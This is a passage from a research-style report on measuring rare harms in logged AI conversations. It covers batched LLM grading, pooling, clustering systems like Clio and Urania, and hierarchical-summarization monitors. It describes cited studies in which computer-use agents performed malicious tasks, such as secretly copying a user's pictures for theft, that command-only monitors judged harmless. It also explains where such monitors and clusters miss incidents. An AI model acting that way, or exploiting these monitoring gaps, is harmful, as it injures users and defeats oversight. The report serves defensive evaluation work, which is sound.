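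Gemini 2.5 Flash found 85% of the relevant references when it read them one at a time, and 98% when it read them in batches of 200. Single grading is therefore not always the most sensitive method, but it is the easiest to interpret because no other item can affect the verdict. Fagerberg and colleagues repeated each test ten times but always kept the references in the same order, so their narrow margins of error don't include the effect of rearranging the batch.

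### When positives are rare in the batch

A grader might be biased toward marking a certain share of each batch as positive. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) reports some evidence of this. Two models screened abstracts for five reviews of software engineering research, first one at a time and then in batches of 20. The share of relevant papers ranged from 2.9% to 53% across the reviews.

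| Share of papers that were relevant | Change in share included by Llama 3.3 | Change in share included by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 points | −0.7 points |
| 3.5% | +4.3 points | +0.6 points |
| 10.5% | +3.5 points | −0.3 points |
| 17.4% | +10.5 points | +6.0 points |
| 53.0% | −25.3 points | −11.0 points |

Batching made Llama 3.3 include more papers in the four reviews where relevant papers were a minority, and far fewer in the balanced review. The researchers suggest the model may move toward including an intermediate share of each batch. They call this an observed pattern rather than an established mechanism because only one review was balanced. GPT-5-mini changed much less in the three reviews with the lowest shares of relevant papers.

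In the review with the fewest relevant papers, Llama's shift added about 140 inclusions, although only 53 papers were relevant. A shift of that size would make an estimate of a rare harm far too high. If 0.1% of conversations were harmful and a grader flagged just an extra 1% of all conversations when grading in batches rather than singly, it would add ten false positives for every harmful conversation.

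Overall scores could hide the problem. In the review where 3.5% of papers were relevant, batching raised Llama's score from 0.37 to 0.46 on a measure that gives extra weight to finding relevant papers. But the model had changed 101 papers from "exclude" to "include", and only 29 of those changes were correct. Telling the models the true share of relevant papers did not change any of Llama's 6,642 batched decisions, so stating the expected prevalence in the prompt may not correct a batched grader.

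### The same comment in different batches

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how neighboring items affect a verdict. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded 2,000 items for each of three tasks: rating the harm in social-media comments, grading short science answers and predicting the star ratings of reviews. Each model graded every item alone and then in batches of 25, using three random arrangements.

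In one example, a model marked a student's correct answer as correct with 97% probability when the answer was graded alone. It marked the same answer partially correct with almost 100% probability in one batch, and correct in another. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items in the first batch made no difference.

For harm and short answers, moving items to a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions. Trivial changes also affect models' decisions, but less: renaming the items or rewording the instructions, whichever had the larger effect, changed 4% to 8%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed fewer decisions when the batch changed, at 6% to 15%. For star ratings, only 3% to 4% of decisions changed, probably because most reviews make the customer's opinion clear.

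These changes hardly showed up in AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen positive item higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 compared with single grading. The table shows the harm results for four of the five models.

| Model | AUROC, alone | AUROC, batched | Comments flagged, alone | Comments flagged, batched | Decisions changed by a new batch |
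|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.781 | 0.777 | 58% | 60% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-4 | 0.827 | 0.835 | 49% | 31% | 13.0% |
| Granite | 0.824 | 0.834 | 59% | 43% | 15.7% |
| GLM-4 | 0.805 | 0.772 | 48% | 48% | 16.2% |

A grader's accuracy can stay the same while its decisions change, because it may make the same number of errors on different comments. If it misjudges 20% of comments in each of two arrangements, and only half of those errors are on the same comments, its accuracy is 80% both times but its decisions differ on 20% of comments.

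Changes in both directions can cancel out and leave the estimated prevalence unaffected. This roughly happened with GLM-4, which flagged 48% of comments both individually and in batches. But Gemma-4 flagged over a third fewer comments in batches, even though its AUROC rose slightly. AUROC depends only on how a grader ranks comments, so a uniform drop in scores would lower the estimated prevalence without changing AUROC. Three of the four larger models also flagged 9 to 17 percentage points fewer comments in batches.

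Xie and Alanwar explain the large number of changed decisions with a simple statistical model. Each comment has an underlying score that follows a bell curve, and the grader flags it if the score passes a threshold. If a share *D* of the variance in scores comes from the batch, and the grader flags the top half of comments, then the share of decisions that differ between two batches is

share changed = arccos(1 − *D*)/π

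When the batch accounts for 1% of the variance, 4.5% of decisions change, and 14.4% change when it accounts for 10%. A small effect on scores can change many decisions because so many comments have scores near the threshold.

When this model is applied to a rare harm, with the grader flagging only the top 0.1% of comments and *D* still at 10%, a new batch changes only about 0.1% of all decisions. But more than half of the comments flagged in one batch would not be flagged in the other. The flagged set would be more stable if real harmful outputs stand out from the rest more clearly than the highest scores on a bell curve do, which they might.

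### What causes the changes, and what voting leaves

The order of the neighboring items had the largest effect in most of Xie and Alanwar's tests. It accounted for 42% to 69% of the difference in underlying scores between two arrangements. The item's own position and the choice of other items in the batch usually mattered less. Reordering only an item's neighbors changed 4% of decisions when the item was in the first position and 10% to 12% when it was in the other positions tested.

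They also edited batches partway through to find out how the effect works. Just before the model wrote its verdict on a chosen item, they replaced its earlier verdicts with those from another batch but kept the texts the same. This changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing the neighboring texts while keeping the earlier verdicts changed 9% to 26%. Both the texts and the model's own previous verdicts therefore influence the next one.

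Smaller batches helped only slightly. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from single grading, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty. The model's confidence wasn't a reliable guide to which decisions would change. A new batch changed 6% to 21% of the decisions the model had made with high confidence when it graded the item alone.

A common remedy is to grade each batch several times in different orders and take the majority verdict. With nine orders, 52% to 60% of the verdict changes between two arrangements still remained. Voting can average out the effects of order and position, but each item has the same neighbors in every vote, so their influence remains. A majority vote also discards how far each score was from the threshold, so even the random changes shrink slowly as votes are added.

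Placing each item in entirely new batches also varies its neighbors. The majority decision across fifteen random batches still disagreed with single grading on 12.6% of decisions on average, compared with 16.0% for one batch, so most of the disagreement was a consistent difference between the two methods. Adjusting the threshold until both methods flagged the same number of items reduced the 12.6% only to 10.4%.

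This difference doesn't prove that single grading is more accurate. In four of ten combinations of model and task, the fifteen-batch majority matched the human label in more than half of the cases where it disagreed with the single verdict. Still, a grader's sensitivity and specificity measured on single conversations may not apply when it grades in batches.

The researchers also saw the effect in a closed model that moderates Chinese video comments in batches of 16. Regrouping comments by topic changed 7% to 9% of its decisions. This is another reason to shuffle conversations before batching them, besides the fact that harmful ones tend to cluster by user or day.

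### Several criteria in one prompt

Developers often grade a single AI output against a list of criteria, called a rubric. They can check one criterion per prompt or several at once. Checking several at once differs from pooling conversations because the grader reads only one output, but it also requires the grader to return several verdicts together.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested how checking several criteria in one prompt affects AI graders' accuracy. They used research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of coding agents' work averaging 49,400 tokens. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which does not depend on how common positives are. For the reports, checking several criteria together had small and mixed effects. For the coding records, all six models became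 less accurate once a prompt contained four or five criteria, often by 10 points or more.

The researchers attribute the loss to evidence scattered through a long record of commands, edits and failures. The comparison used only a fifth of their data, about 170 coding items, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Still, logged conversations with AI agents are likely to resemble these records more than they resemble tweets, so the result is a reason to be cautious about batching such conversations.

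*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that checking all criteria together reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. The smaller of the two graders, Qwen2.5-3B, became more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those near the beginning and middle of the list. The larger grader, GPT-OSS-20B, was much less affected.

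A grader biased toward agreeing that a reply "avoids dangerous advice" would underestimate harm, while one biased toward agreeing that it "contains dangerous advice" would overestimate it.

### How stable accuracy can hide a biased prevalence

When harm is rare, overall accuracy is almost no guide to sensitivity. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, a grader that clears every conversation is 99.9% accurate. Suppose an analyst runs a grader on 10,000 conversations, 10 of which are harmful, and corrects the flag rate using the sensitivity and specificity measured when the grader saw one conversation at a time. The table shows what happens if either value changes when conversations are graded in batches.

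| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Flags | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single grading | 90% | 99.5% | 99.49% | 59 | 0.10% |
| Batches, more missed cases | 45% | 99.5% | 99.45% | 54 | 0.05% |
| Batches, more false alarms | 90% | 99.0% | 98.99% | 109 | 0.66% |

Halving the sensitivity halves the estimated prevalence but lowers accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points. Raising the false-alarm rate by half a percentage point makes the estimate more than six times too high and lowers accuracy by half a point. Both changes would pass a test that allows accuracy to fall by 2 points.

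In the tweet experiment, where 59% of tweets were in the positive class, the same fall in sensitivity from 90% to 45% would lower accuracy by nearly 27 points. The small losses of accuracy that Pipal and colleagues measured therefore make such a large fall unlikely on their data. But a 2-point loss of accuracy could come from a fall of almost 5 points in specificity, since only 41% of the tweets were negative. In a log of 10,000 conversations, 10 of them harmful, a fall in specificity of that size would add nearly 500 false flags.

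An analyst could correct a batched estimate by calibrating the grader on batches like those in the main sample, with harmful conversations just as rare. A calibration set with half harmful conversations could give misleading values, because results from Hida and colleagues suggest that a grader's behavior may depend on the share of positives around each item.

### No direct test on AI conversations

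There is no published comparison of single and batched grading on logged AI conversations. The closest evidence is Xie and Alanwar's work on social-media comments, which were written by people rather than AI systems and were at most 300 characters long. The models flagged roughly half of these comments when grading them one at a time.

A conversation with an AI system can be hundreds of times longer, and the harm may lie in a single reply. In a batch, that reply might stand out among 24 harmless conversations about spreadsheets, or the grader might overlook it because the prompt is so long.

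The text experiments also asked for a separate verdict on each item or criterion. They did not test whether a grader can reliably detect if a batch contains *any* harmful conversations, or estimate what share are harmful. The image networks could do something similar, but only after training on pools. The best models available in late 2026 may be less sensitive to neighboring items than the older or smaller models used in the batching experiments.

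### What batching saves

Batching saves money mainly because the grader processes its instructions once per batch instead of once per item. If the instructions are *S* tokens long and each item is *L* tokens, grading items one at a time uses *S* + *L* input tokens per item, while grading them in batches of *k* uses *S*/*k* + *L*.

Matter and colleagues used instructions about 500 tokens long, and the average post was about 50 tokens. Labeling posts one at a time therefore took about 550 tokens per post. Labeling them in batches of 50 took about 60, because each batch needed only one copy of the instructions. At the price they paid, labeling 33,028 posts would have cost about $180 one at a time and $20 in batches.

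The saving is small for long conversations. With the same instructions, grading a 5,000-token conversation takes 5,500 tokens alone and 5,010 tokens per conversation in a batch of 50, a saving of 9%. The whole batch would be about 250,500 tokens. For a coding record of 49,400 tokens, the saving would be at most 1%.

Prompt caching can provide most of this saving without batching. When many prompts begin with the same text, the provider stores the processed text and charges less to reuse it. If cached tokens cost a fraction *c* of the normal price, a single item costs as much as *cS* + *L* uncached tokens, apart from the one-time cost of storing the instructions. Xie and Alanwar report that cached tokens cost at most a tenth of the normal price for Anthropic's models and for OpenAI's from GPT-5.6 onward.

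| Input cost per item, in full-price tokens | 50-token posts | 5,000-token conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Single grading | 550 | 5,500 |
| Batches of 50 | 60 | 5,010 |
| Single grading, cached instructions | 100 | 5,050 |
| Batches of 50, cached instructions | 51 | 5,001 |

Caching saves 92% as much as uncached batching in both columns. Single grading with a cache still costs two-thirds more than batching for short posts, which could matter to someone labeling millions of them, but less than 1% more for long conversations. It costs the same as uncached batches of ten, whatever the length of the items, because each item incurs a tenth of the instruction cost either way.

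Caching works only if the instructions come before the conversation, and the two companies cache only shared text of at least 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. Instructions of 500 tokens would fall just short of the lowest minimum, so an analyst might need to add examples or more detailed definitions. Organizations that run their own models can reuse shared text of any length at almost no cost.

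Caching also weakens the earlier case for yes-or-no pools of 60, which reduced the cost by about 65% by sharing a fixed 2,000 tokens per request. If those tokens were all instructions, caching them would reduce the cost of grading a 1,000-token conversation on its own by 60%, from 3,000 tokens to 1,200.

The grader's answers add to the cost, and caching does not make them cheaper. Pipal and colleagues list output token prices that are four to eight times input token prices. A verdict of a few words costs little, but at five times the input price, a 200-token explanation costs as much as reading 1,000 tokens. Batching does not reduce this cost if the prompt asks for an explanation of every verdict. If one 200-token explanation were enough for a pool of 50 conversations of 5,000 tokens each, giving the pool a single yes-or-no verdict could reduce the total grading cost by about 17% compared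 with grading each conversation separately with a cache.

Repeated votes quickly cancel out the tokens saved by batching. Without caching, grading 50-token posts in batches of 50, in nine different orders, would use 540 tokens per post, almost as many as the 550 for grading each post alone. For 5,000-token conversations, the same method would use about 45,000 tokens per conversation, about eight times the 5,500 for grading each one alone.

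## What pooled results lose about rare severe incidents

Pооled results can give a good estimate of prevalence and still provide almost no information about severe incidents. The sample may not include a severe incident, or the grader may overlook it in a pool. Even if the grader counts it, the pooled result does not record how severe it was or which conversation it came from. Larger pools make the sample more likely to include the incident, but they also make it easier to overlook and harder to trace.

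### Coverage against sensitivity

Suppose severe incidents occur at a rate *q* and the analyst can afford *m* tests. Let Se(*k*) be the chance that the grader recognizes a severe incident in a pool of *k* conversations, so that Se(1) is the chance when it reads the conversation alone. Testing single conversations should find *m* × *q* × Se(1) incidents on average. Pools cover *k* times as many conversations and should find about *m* × *k* × *q* × Se(*k*), provided that incidents are too rare for two to share a pool. Pooling therefore finds more severe incidents per test when

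*k* × Se(*k*) > Se(1)

This condition is easy to meet. If one conversation in a million contains a severe incident and Se(1) is 90%, then 10,000 single tests will detect 0.009 incidents on average. The same number of tests on pools of 100 covers a million conversations. If Se(100) is only 30%, the pooled tests will still detect 0.3 incidents on average, 33 times as many. Pooling would detect slightly more incidents than single tests even if Se(100) were 1%.

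Larger pools bring diminishing returns. With the dilution curve that Yang and Hong used in their simulations and *d* = 0.05, testing pools of 10 finds 6.9 times as many incidents per test as grading outputs one at a time, and testing pools of 100 finds 17 times as many. The gain cannot exceed 1/*d*, or 20 times, at any pool size.

Per conversation covered, pooling does worse. Grading the same million conversations one at a time would find 0.9 incidents on average, three times as many as the pools. This comparison matters more for AI graders, which have to read every conversation. If a request has a fixed cost of *F* tokens and each conversation is *L* tokens long, pooling finds more incidents per token only when

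Se(*k*)/Se(1) > (*F* + *kL*)/(*k*(*F* + *L*))

The table shows how much of its single-conversation sensitivity a grader must keep in pools of 60 for pooling to be worthwhile. The instructions are 2,000 tokens long, and caching reduces their price to a tenth.

| | 1,000-token conversations | 5,000-token conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions at full price | 34% | 72% |
| Cached instructions | 84% | 96% |

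A grader with cached instructions and long conversations can therefore afford to lose almost no sensitivity.

### Severe but inconspicuous outputs

Severe outputs might be easier to notice than minor ones. Instructions for making a nerve agent would probably stand out among 99 conversations about homework. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes Anthropic's system for summarizing and clustering conversations with Claude, provides some evidence for this. People checked 200 of the summaries against the original conversations. The main fault was that summaries of long, multi-topic conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests, though they typically kept the more harmful ones.

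An output's wording largely determines how conspicuous it is, so an output with severe consequences can be easy to miss. A reply that calmly confirms a delusion, or recommends a dose that is dangerous for that particular patient, can read like ordinary help. When GPT-4 labeled forum posts in larger batches, it labeled fewer of them as violent, and the drop was about twice as large for implicit violence as for explicit violence. A weak signal can also have severe results in blood screening. In England, a transfusion caused a fulminant hepatitis E infection despite pooled tests.

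In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents that operate computers 52 malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing passwords, and had other models monitor them. In one task, an agent secretly copied a user's pictures into a folder for later theft. A monitor that saw only the commands judged them harmless, since a backup would use the same ones. A monitor that also saw the task and the agent's reasoning recognized the theft. Monitors detected the computer tasks less often than ordinary malicious requests, such as asking for a drug recipe.

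If pooling mainly hides subtle cases, it also makes severe incidents look more obvious than they are. Suppose half of severe incidents are obvious and half are subtle, and a pooled grader catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. It will find 55% of severe incidents, and 82% of those it finds will be obvious. An analyst who had calibrated the grader only on obvious examples would assume a sensitivity of 90% and underestimate the rate of severe incidents by about 40%.

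### Two logs with the same average severity

Average severity can be misleading even if the grader scores every conversation correctly. Suppose each conversation has a severity score, with 0 for no harm and 1 for minor harm. The two logs below have the same mean severity.

| | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with severity 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Conversations with severity 5,000 | None | One in a million |
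| Mean severity | 0.01 | 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01 |
| Standard error with 10,000 conversations | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Conversations needed for a relative error of 10% | About 10,000 | About 25 million |

If we draw random samples of 10,000 conversations from log B, 99% of them will contain no severe case. The average severity in those samples will be about 0.005, half the true mean. In the other 1%, it will be about 0.505, or 50 times the true mean. The sample average is unbiased, because 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 0.01, but it is almost always too low.

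If a sample misses the severe case, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.0036 to 0.0064, which looks precise but excludes the true mean, so an analyst would have no warning of the error. An analyst comparing the two logs would usually conclude that log B was about half as harmful as log A.

Averaged pools could help by covering more of the log. With 10,000 pools of 100 outputs, the analyst would have a 63% chance of including at least one severe case. If that case scored 5,000, it would raise its pool's average to at least 50, which would be hard to miss. But graders generally use much shorter scales, such as the four levels in the study by Sharma and colleagues. If those levels are scored from 0 to 3, one severe case raises the average of a pool of 100 by 0.03, as much as three mild cases would.

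Yes-or-no verdicts discard severity. Even if a perfect grader read both logs in full, an analyst who reported only the prevalence of harm would give 1% for log A and 0.5001% for log B, so log B would look about twice as safe.

### The dispute over hot spots

Environmental scientists disagree about a similar problem with soil. A hot spot is a small area with much more contamination than its surroundings, and mixing its soil with cleaner soil hides how contaminated it is. Some argue that this hardly matters because health risks depend on average contamination, while others want a separate limit for hot spots.

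In *Hot Spots*, Crumbling (2014) argues for using the average. Crumbling, who worked at EPA, was responding to people in training courses who worried that composites would miss hot spots, and offered a personal interpretation rather than EPA policy. EPA's risk assessment guidance uses the mean concentration across an exposure unit, the area over which a person comes into contact with the soil, because people are unlikely to remain in contact with the most contaminated spot for years. On this view, a hot spot matters only to the extent that it raises the mean, and a composite with enough increments includes it in roughly the right proportion.

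Crumbling also argues that single samples are worse than composites at finding hot spots. In one project, the risk assessor rejected composites for fear of missing hot spots and accepted one sample from each 175-foot square of a grid. A circular hot spot would have needed to cover about 34,600 square feet, more than a whole square, to have a 95% chance of being sampled. If each square's sample had combined 36 increments, a hot spot of 960 square feet would have had the same chance, with the same number of laboratory tests.

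However, this comparison concerns coverage. If only one of the 36 increments came from the hot spot, it would contribute a thirty-sixth of its concentration to the composite result. That result might look unremarkable, and it would not show where the hot spot was.

Crumbling also argues that a limit on every possible sample is almost impossible to verify. The top inch of soil in a plot of 30 square yards contains 1.4 million potential one-gram samples. To show with 99% confidence that at least 99% of them comply, an investigator needs 459 samples with none above the limit, because 0.99^459 is just under 1%. A tolerance of 1% would be far too lax for severe incidents in a log. By the same calculation, showing with 99% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 4.6 million conversations with no severe incidents.

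Crumbling allows an exception for places such as a children's play area, where people have more contact with the soil. The play area becomes a separate exposure unit with its own composite.

Vitkus (2012) argues for a separate limit in *Technical Bases and Guidance for the Use of Composite Soil Sampling*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A former nuclear site has to meet a limit on its average radioactivity and a higher limit for small areas, called hot spots. In an example with plutonium-238, the average limit is 31 picocuries per gram, and the limit for a hot spot depends on its size.

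| Area of hot spot | Limit (picocuries per gram) | Area × limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m² | 3,249 | 32,490 |
| 50 m² | 685 | 34,250 |
| 200 m² | 174 | 34,800 |

The last column is nearly constant, so the rule allows about the same total amount of plutonium in a hot spot of any size. A plot can still exceed the hot-spot limit while meeting the average limit. For example, a plot of 2,000 square meters that is clean except for 10 square meters at 5,000 picocuries per gram has an average of 25 picocuries per gram.

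Vitkus illustrates what composites lose with ten locations whose concentrations are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Combining the odd-numbered concentrations into one composite and the even-numbered ones into another gives readings of 5 and 6. The mean is still 5.5, but the standard deviation falls from 2.9 to 0.5, and the highest reading falls from 10 to 6.

Vitkus recommends 3 to 6 increments in most composites and never more than 10, because a composite of many increments is harder to make representative, but ITRC recommends 30 to 100 for estimating a mean. Vitkus also mentions a proposal to retest a composite of *k* increments when it reaches the limit divided by √*k* instead of by *k*. This would avoid many unnecessary retests but miss an isolated hot spot. In a composite of four, one increment at the limit and three clean ones would measure a quarter of the limit, which is below the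 retest trigger of half the limit.

### Which AI harms can be averaged

The two positions differ mainly on whether harm depends only on total exposure, and on whether people are exposed to the whole area or a small part of it. The answers depend on the type of AI harm.

A pooled estimate of prevalence is a reasonable summary of harms that are individually small but add up across many conversations, such as minor factual errors, mild flattery or calculator hacking. Someone who reads hundreds of replies will encounter some of them, and halving their rate will roughly halve the harm.

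For some other harms, an average is suitable only if it is taken over the right unit. Suppose a chatbot confirms a false belief in 1,000 conversations. The effect on each person may be slight if every conversation is with someone different, but it could be grave if all 1,000 are with one person who is losing touch with reality. The average over the log is the same in both cases. The exposure unit should therefore be the user, much as a play area is sampled separately from the rest of a yard.

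A separate limit makes sense for irreversible harms that a single output can cause, such as encouraging a suicide or helping someone build a weapon. An average can reflect the exposure of someone who lives on contaminated land, because they walk over the clean parts too, but a person harmed by one conversation gets no benefit from the millions of harmless conversations other people had.

A mean severity score could cover both kinds of harm, but only if people agree on how many minor harms equal a severe one. If the severe cases in log B scored 50,000 instead of 5,000, its mean severity would be 0.055, more than five times that of log A, so the choice of score would determine which log looked worse. Even if people agreed on the score, most samples would still contain no severe case. Both problems are reasons to report the rate of severe incidents separately.

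### How Clio groups conversations

Summaries and clusters are also a form of pooling, because one description stands for many conversations. Clio produces its descriptions in several steps.

1. An AI model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences and without identifying details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then assigns every conversation to the cluster with the nearest center.
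3. The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A second model reads 50 randomly chosen answers from each remaining cluster, along with 50 similar answers from outside it, and writes a name and a description.
5. A model removes any cluster whose description contains private information, and the system arranges the rest in a hierarchy.

Tamkin and colleagues do not publish the minimum sizes. They also withhold the number of clusters, since it could help abusers estimate how much coordinated activity would go undetected. If the minimum were 25 conversations, a type of behavior would have to occur in about 25 of every million conversations to reach that minimum in a sample of a million, even if the algorithm put every case in the same cluster. A behavior with a rate of one in a million would appear about once in that sample, far below the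 minimum.

A single severe conversation will probably not form its own cluster. The algorithm has to put it somewhere, so a conversation in which the AI talked a patient out of chemotherapy might join a large cluster about cancer treatments. If that cluster held 1,000 conversations, the model writing the description would have only a 5% chance of reading about this one. Its instructions also call for a name that reflects most of the statements "rather than reflecting only one or two", so the incident would be counted as an ordinary medical question.

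Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but consequential events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a behavior is absent. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy check, and a few authorized employees can trace results to individual accounts. This makes small clusters visible, but investigators may still miss a severe conversation inside a large one.

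Clustering saves little reading because a model first reads each conversation separately. The researchers estimate that this step accounts for $45 of the $48.81 cost of processing 100,000 conversations. Information about individual incidents is available at this step, but the later steps remove it.

### Why small clusters stay hidden

Companies have a good reason to withhold small clusters. Anthropic explains that rare topics might be specific to individuals. For example, a description of an unusual medical problem could identify the one person who asked about it.

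In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested how easily cluster descriptions can expose private details. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other distinctive strings in about 60% of them. Software grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and described each one by quoting examples. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had descriptions that revealed at least one.

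Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted text that looked like personal details. No planted strings appeared in the remaining descriptions, but this result is limited because the deletion rules included patterns designed to match those strings. Mehta also applied both measures together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the minimum cluster size contributed.

The minimum size reduced the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32. The removed clusters contained only about 7% of the planted strings, which suggests that they held a similarly small share of the conversations. A minimum size can therefore remove many of a log's unusual topics while barely changing its totals.

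Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside research groups received results from Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Privacy testers at Imperial College London could not identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. In response, Anthropic said it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies, which would improve privacy but make rare incidents even less visible.

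Readers can sometimes work out a withheld count from the published figures. If 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations have low user frustration and 29% have medium, the one remaining conversation must have been rated high. A reader could learn in the same way that one severe incident occurred, but not what happened in it.

Clusters can also exaggerate harm. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask the model to identify a problem in every conversation, it will report one even in ordinary conversations. The instructions for describing clusters slightly favor names that clearly describe harmful behavior. Clusters may therefore make common conversations look worse than they are and still omit the worst conversation in the log.

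### Urania and the limits of differential privacy

Clio's privacy protections depend on a model following instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe a Google system with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It limits how much adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any published result:

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

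A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The guarantee applies equally to severe incidents and private confessions. At the strictest setting tested, the ε values for the steps add up to 5, and e⁵ is about 150. If a report had a one-in-a-million chance of describing an incident that never happened, its chance of describing the same incident after it happened once would be at most about 150 in a million, plus δ. At the loosest setting, the ε values add up to 17, and e¹⁷ is about 24 million, so the guarantee would not rule out a clear description of the incident.

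Like Clio, Urania starts by writing a short summary of each conversation and converting each summary into numbers. Its next steps add random noise or restrict what the output can contain.

1. A differentially private version of k-means calculates approximate cluster centers, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
2. The system adds random noise to the size of each cluster and skips the cluster if the result is below a threshold, τ.
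3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent.
4. A model writes the cluster's description from these keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

The noise added to a cluster's size is a whole number *z*, drawn with probability proportional to e^(−ε|*z*|). The researchers set ε to 1 for this step, so the noise is zero 46% of the time and five or more in either direction only about 1% of the time. They give no value for τ, but if it were 10, a cluster with one conversation would pass about once in 11,000 attempts.

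A rare harm also can't appear in any description if no word on the keyword list describes it. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The system without differential privacy labeled the cluster as Russian language support, while Urania labeled it "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared its descriptions with those from a simplified version of Clio and measured how many of that version's topics Urania also covered.

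| ε for clustering and for keywords | Topics covered | Average similarity of descriptions | AI judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 72% | 0.750 | 62% |
| 8 and 4 | 46% | 0.749 | 65% |
| 4 and 2 | 27% | 0.748 | 69% |
| 2 and 1 | 8% | 0.774 | 64% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. The first increase in privacy removed 11% of the clusters but reduced topic coverage by 36%. The researchers suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out certain types of conversation, but they could not determine which.

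The other two measures do not reflect this loss, so an analyst could see good scores for summary quality while most of the rarer topics had disappeared. Average similarity was highest at the strictest setting, when 92% of the topics were missing, because it compares each description Urania did produce with the nearest one from the other system. The AI judge likewise rated only how well a description fitted a given conversation.

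### Harms that appear only across conversations

Grouping conversations can also reveal harms that don't appear in any single conversation. Tamkin and colleagues found a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. An investigation found that the accounts were working together to produce spam. Grading each conversation separately would have missed this because none of them broke Anthropic's rules on its own.

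Weak evidence accumulates. Suppose one user in 1,000 runs a click farm, which generates fake clicks on advertisements, and each recorded click would be 1.2 times as likely from a click farm as from an ordinary user. One click hardly changes the odds that a user runs a click farm, but fifty independent clicks multiply them by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, from about 1 to 1,000 to about 9 to 1 in favor.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for such patterns when Claude operates a computer. A model first summarizes each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions.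 If a human reviewer agrees that the pattern looks harmful, they read the cited interactions and a random selection of others.

This approach keeps much of the information that Clio discards, because the report records severity and cites its sources. Reviewers judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough for deciding whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. If severe incidents were no more likely to be left out than anything else, the first stage would lose about 2% of them. The researchers describe the reports as highly reliable but give no such percentages for the second stage, where a single severe interaction could be lost among hundreds.

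The method also flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, a harm that nobody had listed in advance. However, apart from known testers, the most harmful behavior Sumers and colleagues had seen was a small amount of advertising spam, so real use had provided little evidence of whether the system catches severe incidents.

Tian and colleagues tested the same approach on their malicious computer tasks. Monitors detected 77% of the tasks on average, and hierarchical summarization improved detection by up to 13%. There were only 52 tasks, so that is at most about seven more detections. The detection rate is calculated only on malicious tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%.

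In these examples, each group contains conversations or actions from the same user, the same task or a coordinated set of accounts. A pool for estimating prevalence needs conversations in random order, which would scatter a click farm's activity among thousands of unrelated conversations. An analyst who wants to estimate prevalence and also detect such activity would have to group the conversations twice.

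## Sampling designs that keep rare severe incidents visible

A pooled result can hide a severe incident. An analyst can add steps that recover some of the information lost in pooling, or choose a design without pools. The four designs below need different data and miss different incidents.

| Design | What it needs | Main cost | Incidents it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool and retest | A stored log and a grader | Reading every conversation at least once | Those the grader overlooks in a pool |
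| Screen, then sample | A stored log, a cheap screening model and a grader | Screening every conversation | Those the screen does not flag |
| Importance sampling | The AI model's weights and a set of queries | Generating and judging replies | Those caused by queries outside the set |
| Incident reports and exposure | Public reports and usage figures | Piecing together an estimate | Those nobody reports |

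### Pooling and retesting

To adapt Dorfman's blood-testing scheme to a log, an analyst has the grader judge each pool of *k* conversations and then every member of a flagged pool separately. The pooled test costs 1/*k* tests per conversation. A conversation also needs a test of its own if its pool is positive, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a perfect grader, the expected cost is

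tests per conversation = 1/*k* + 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

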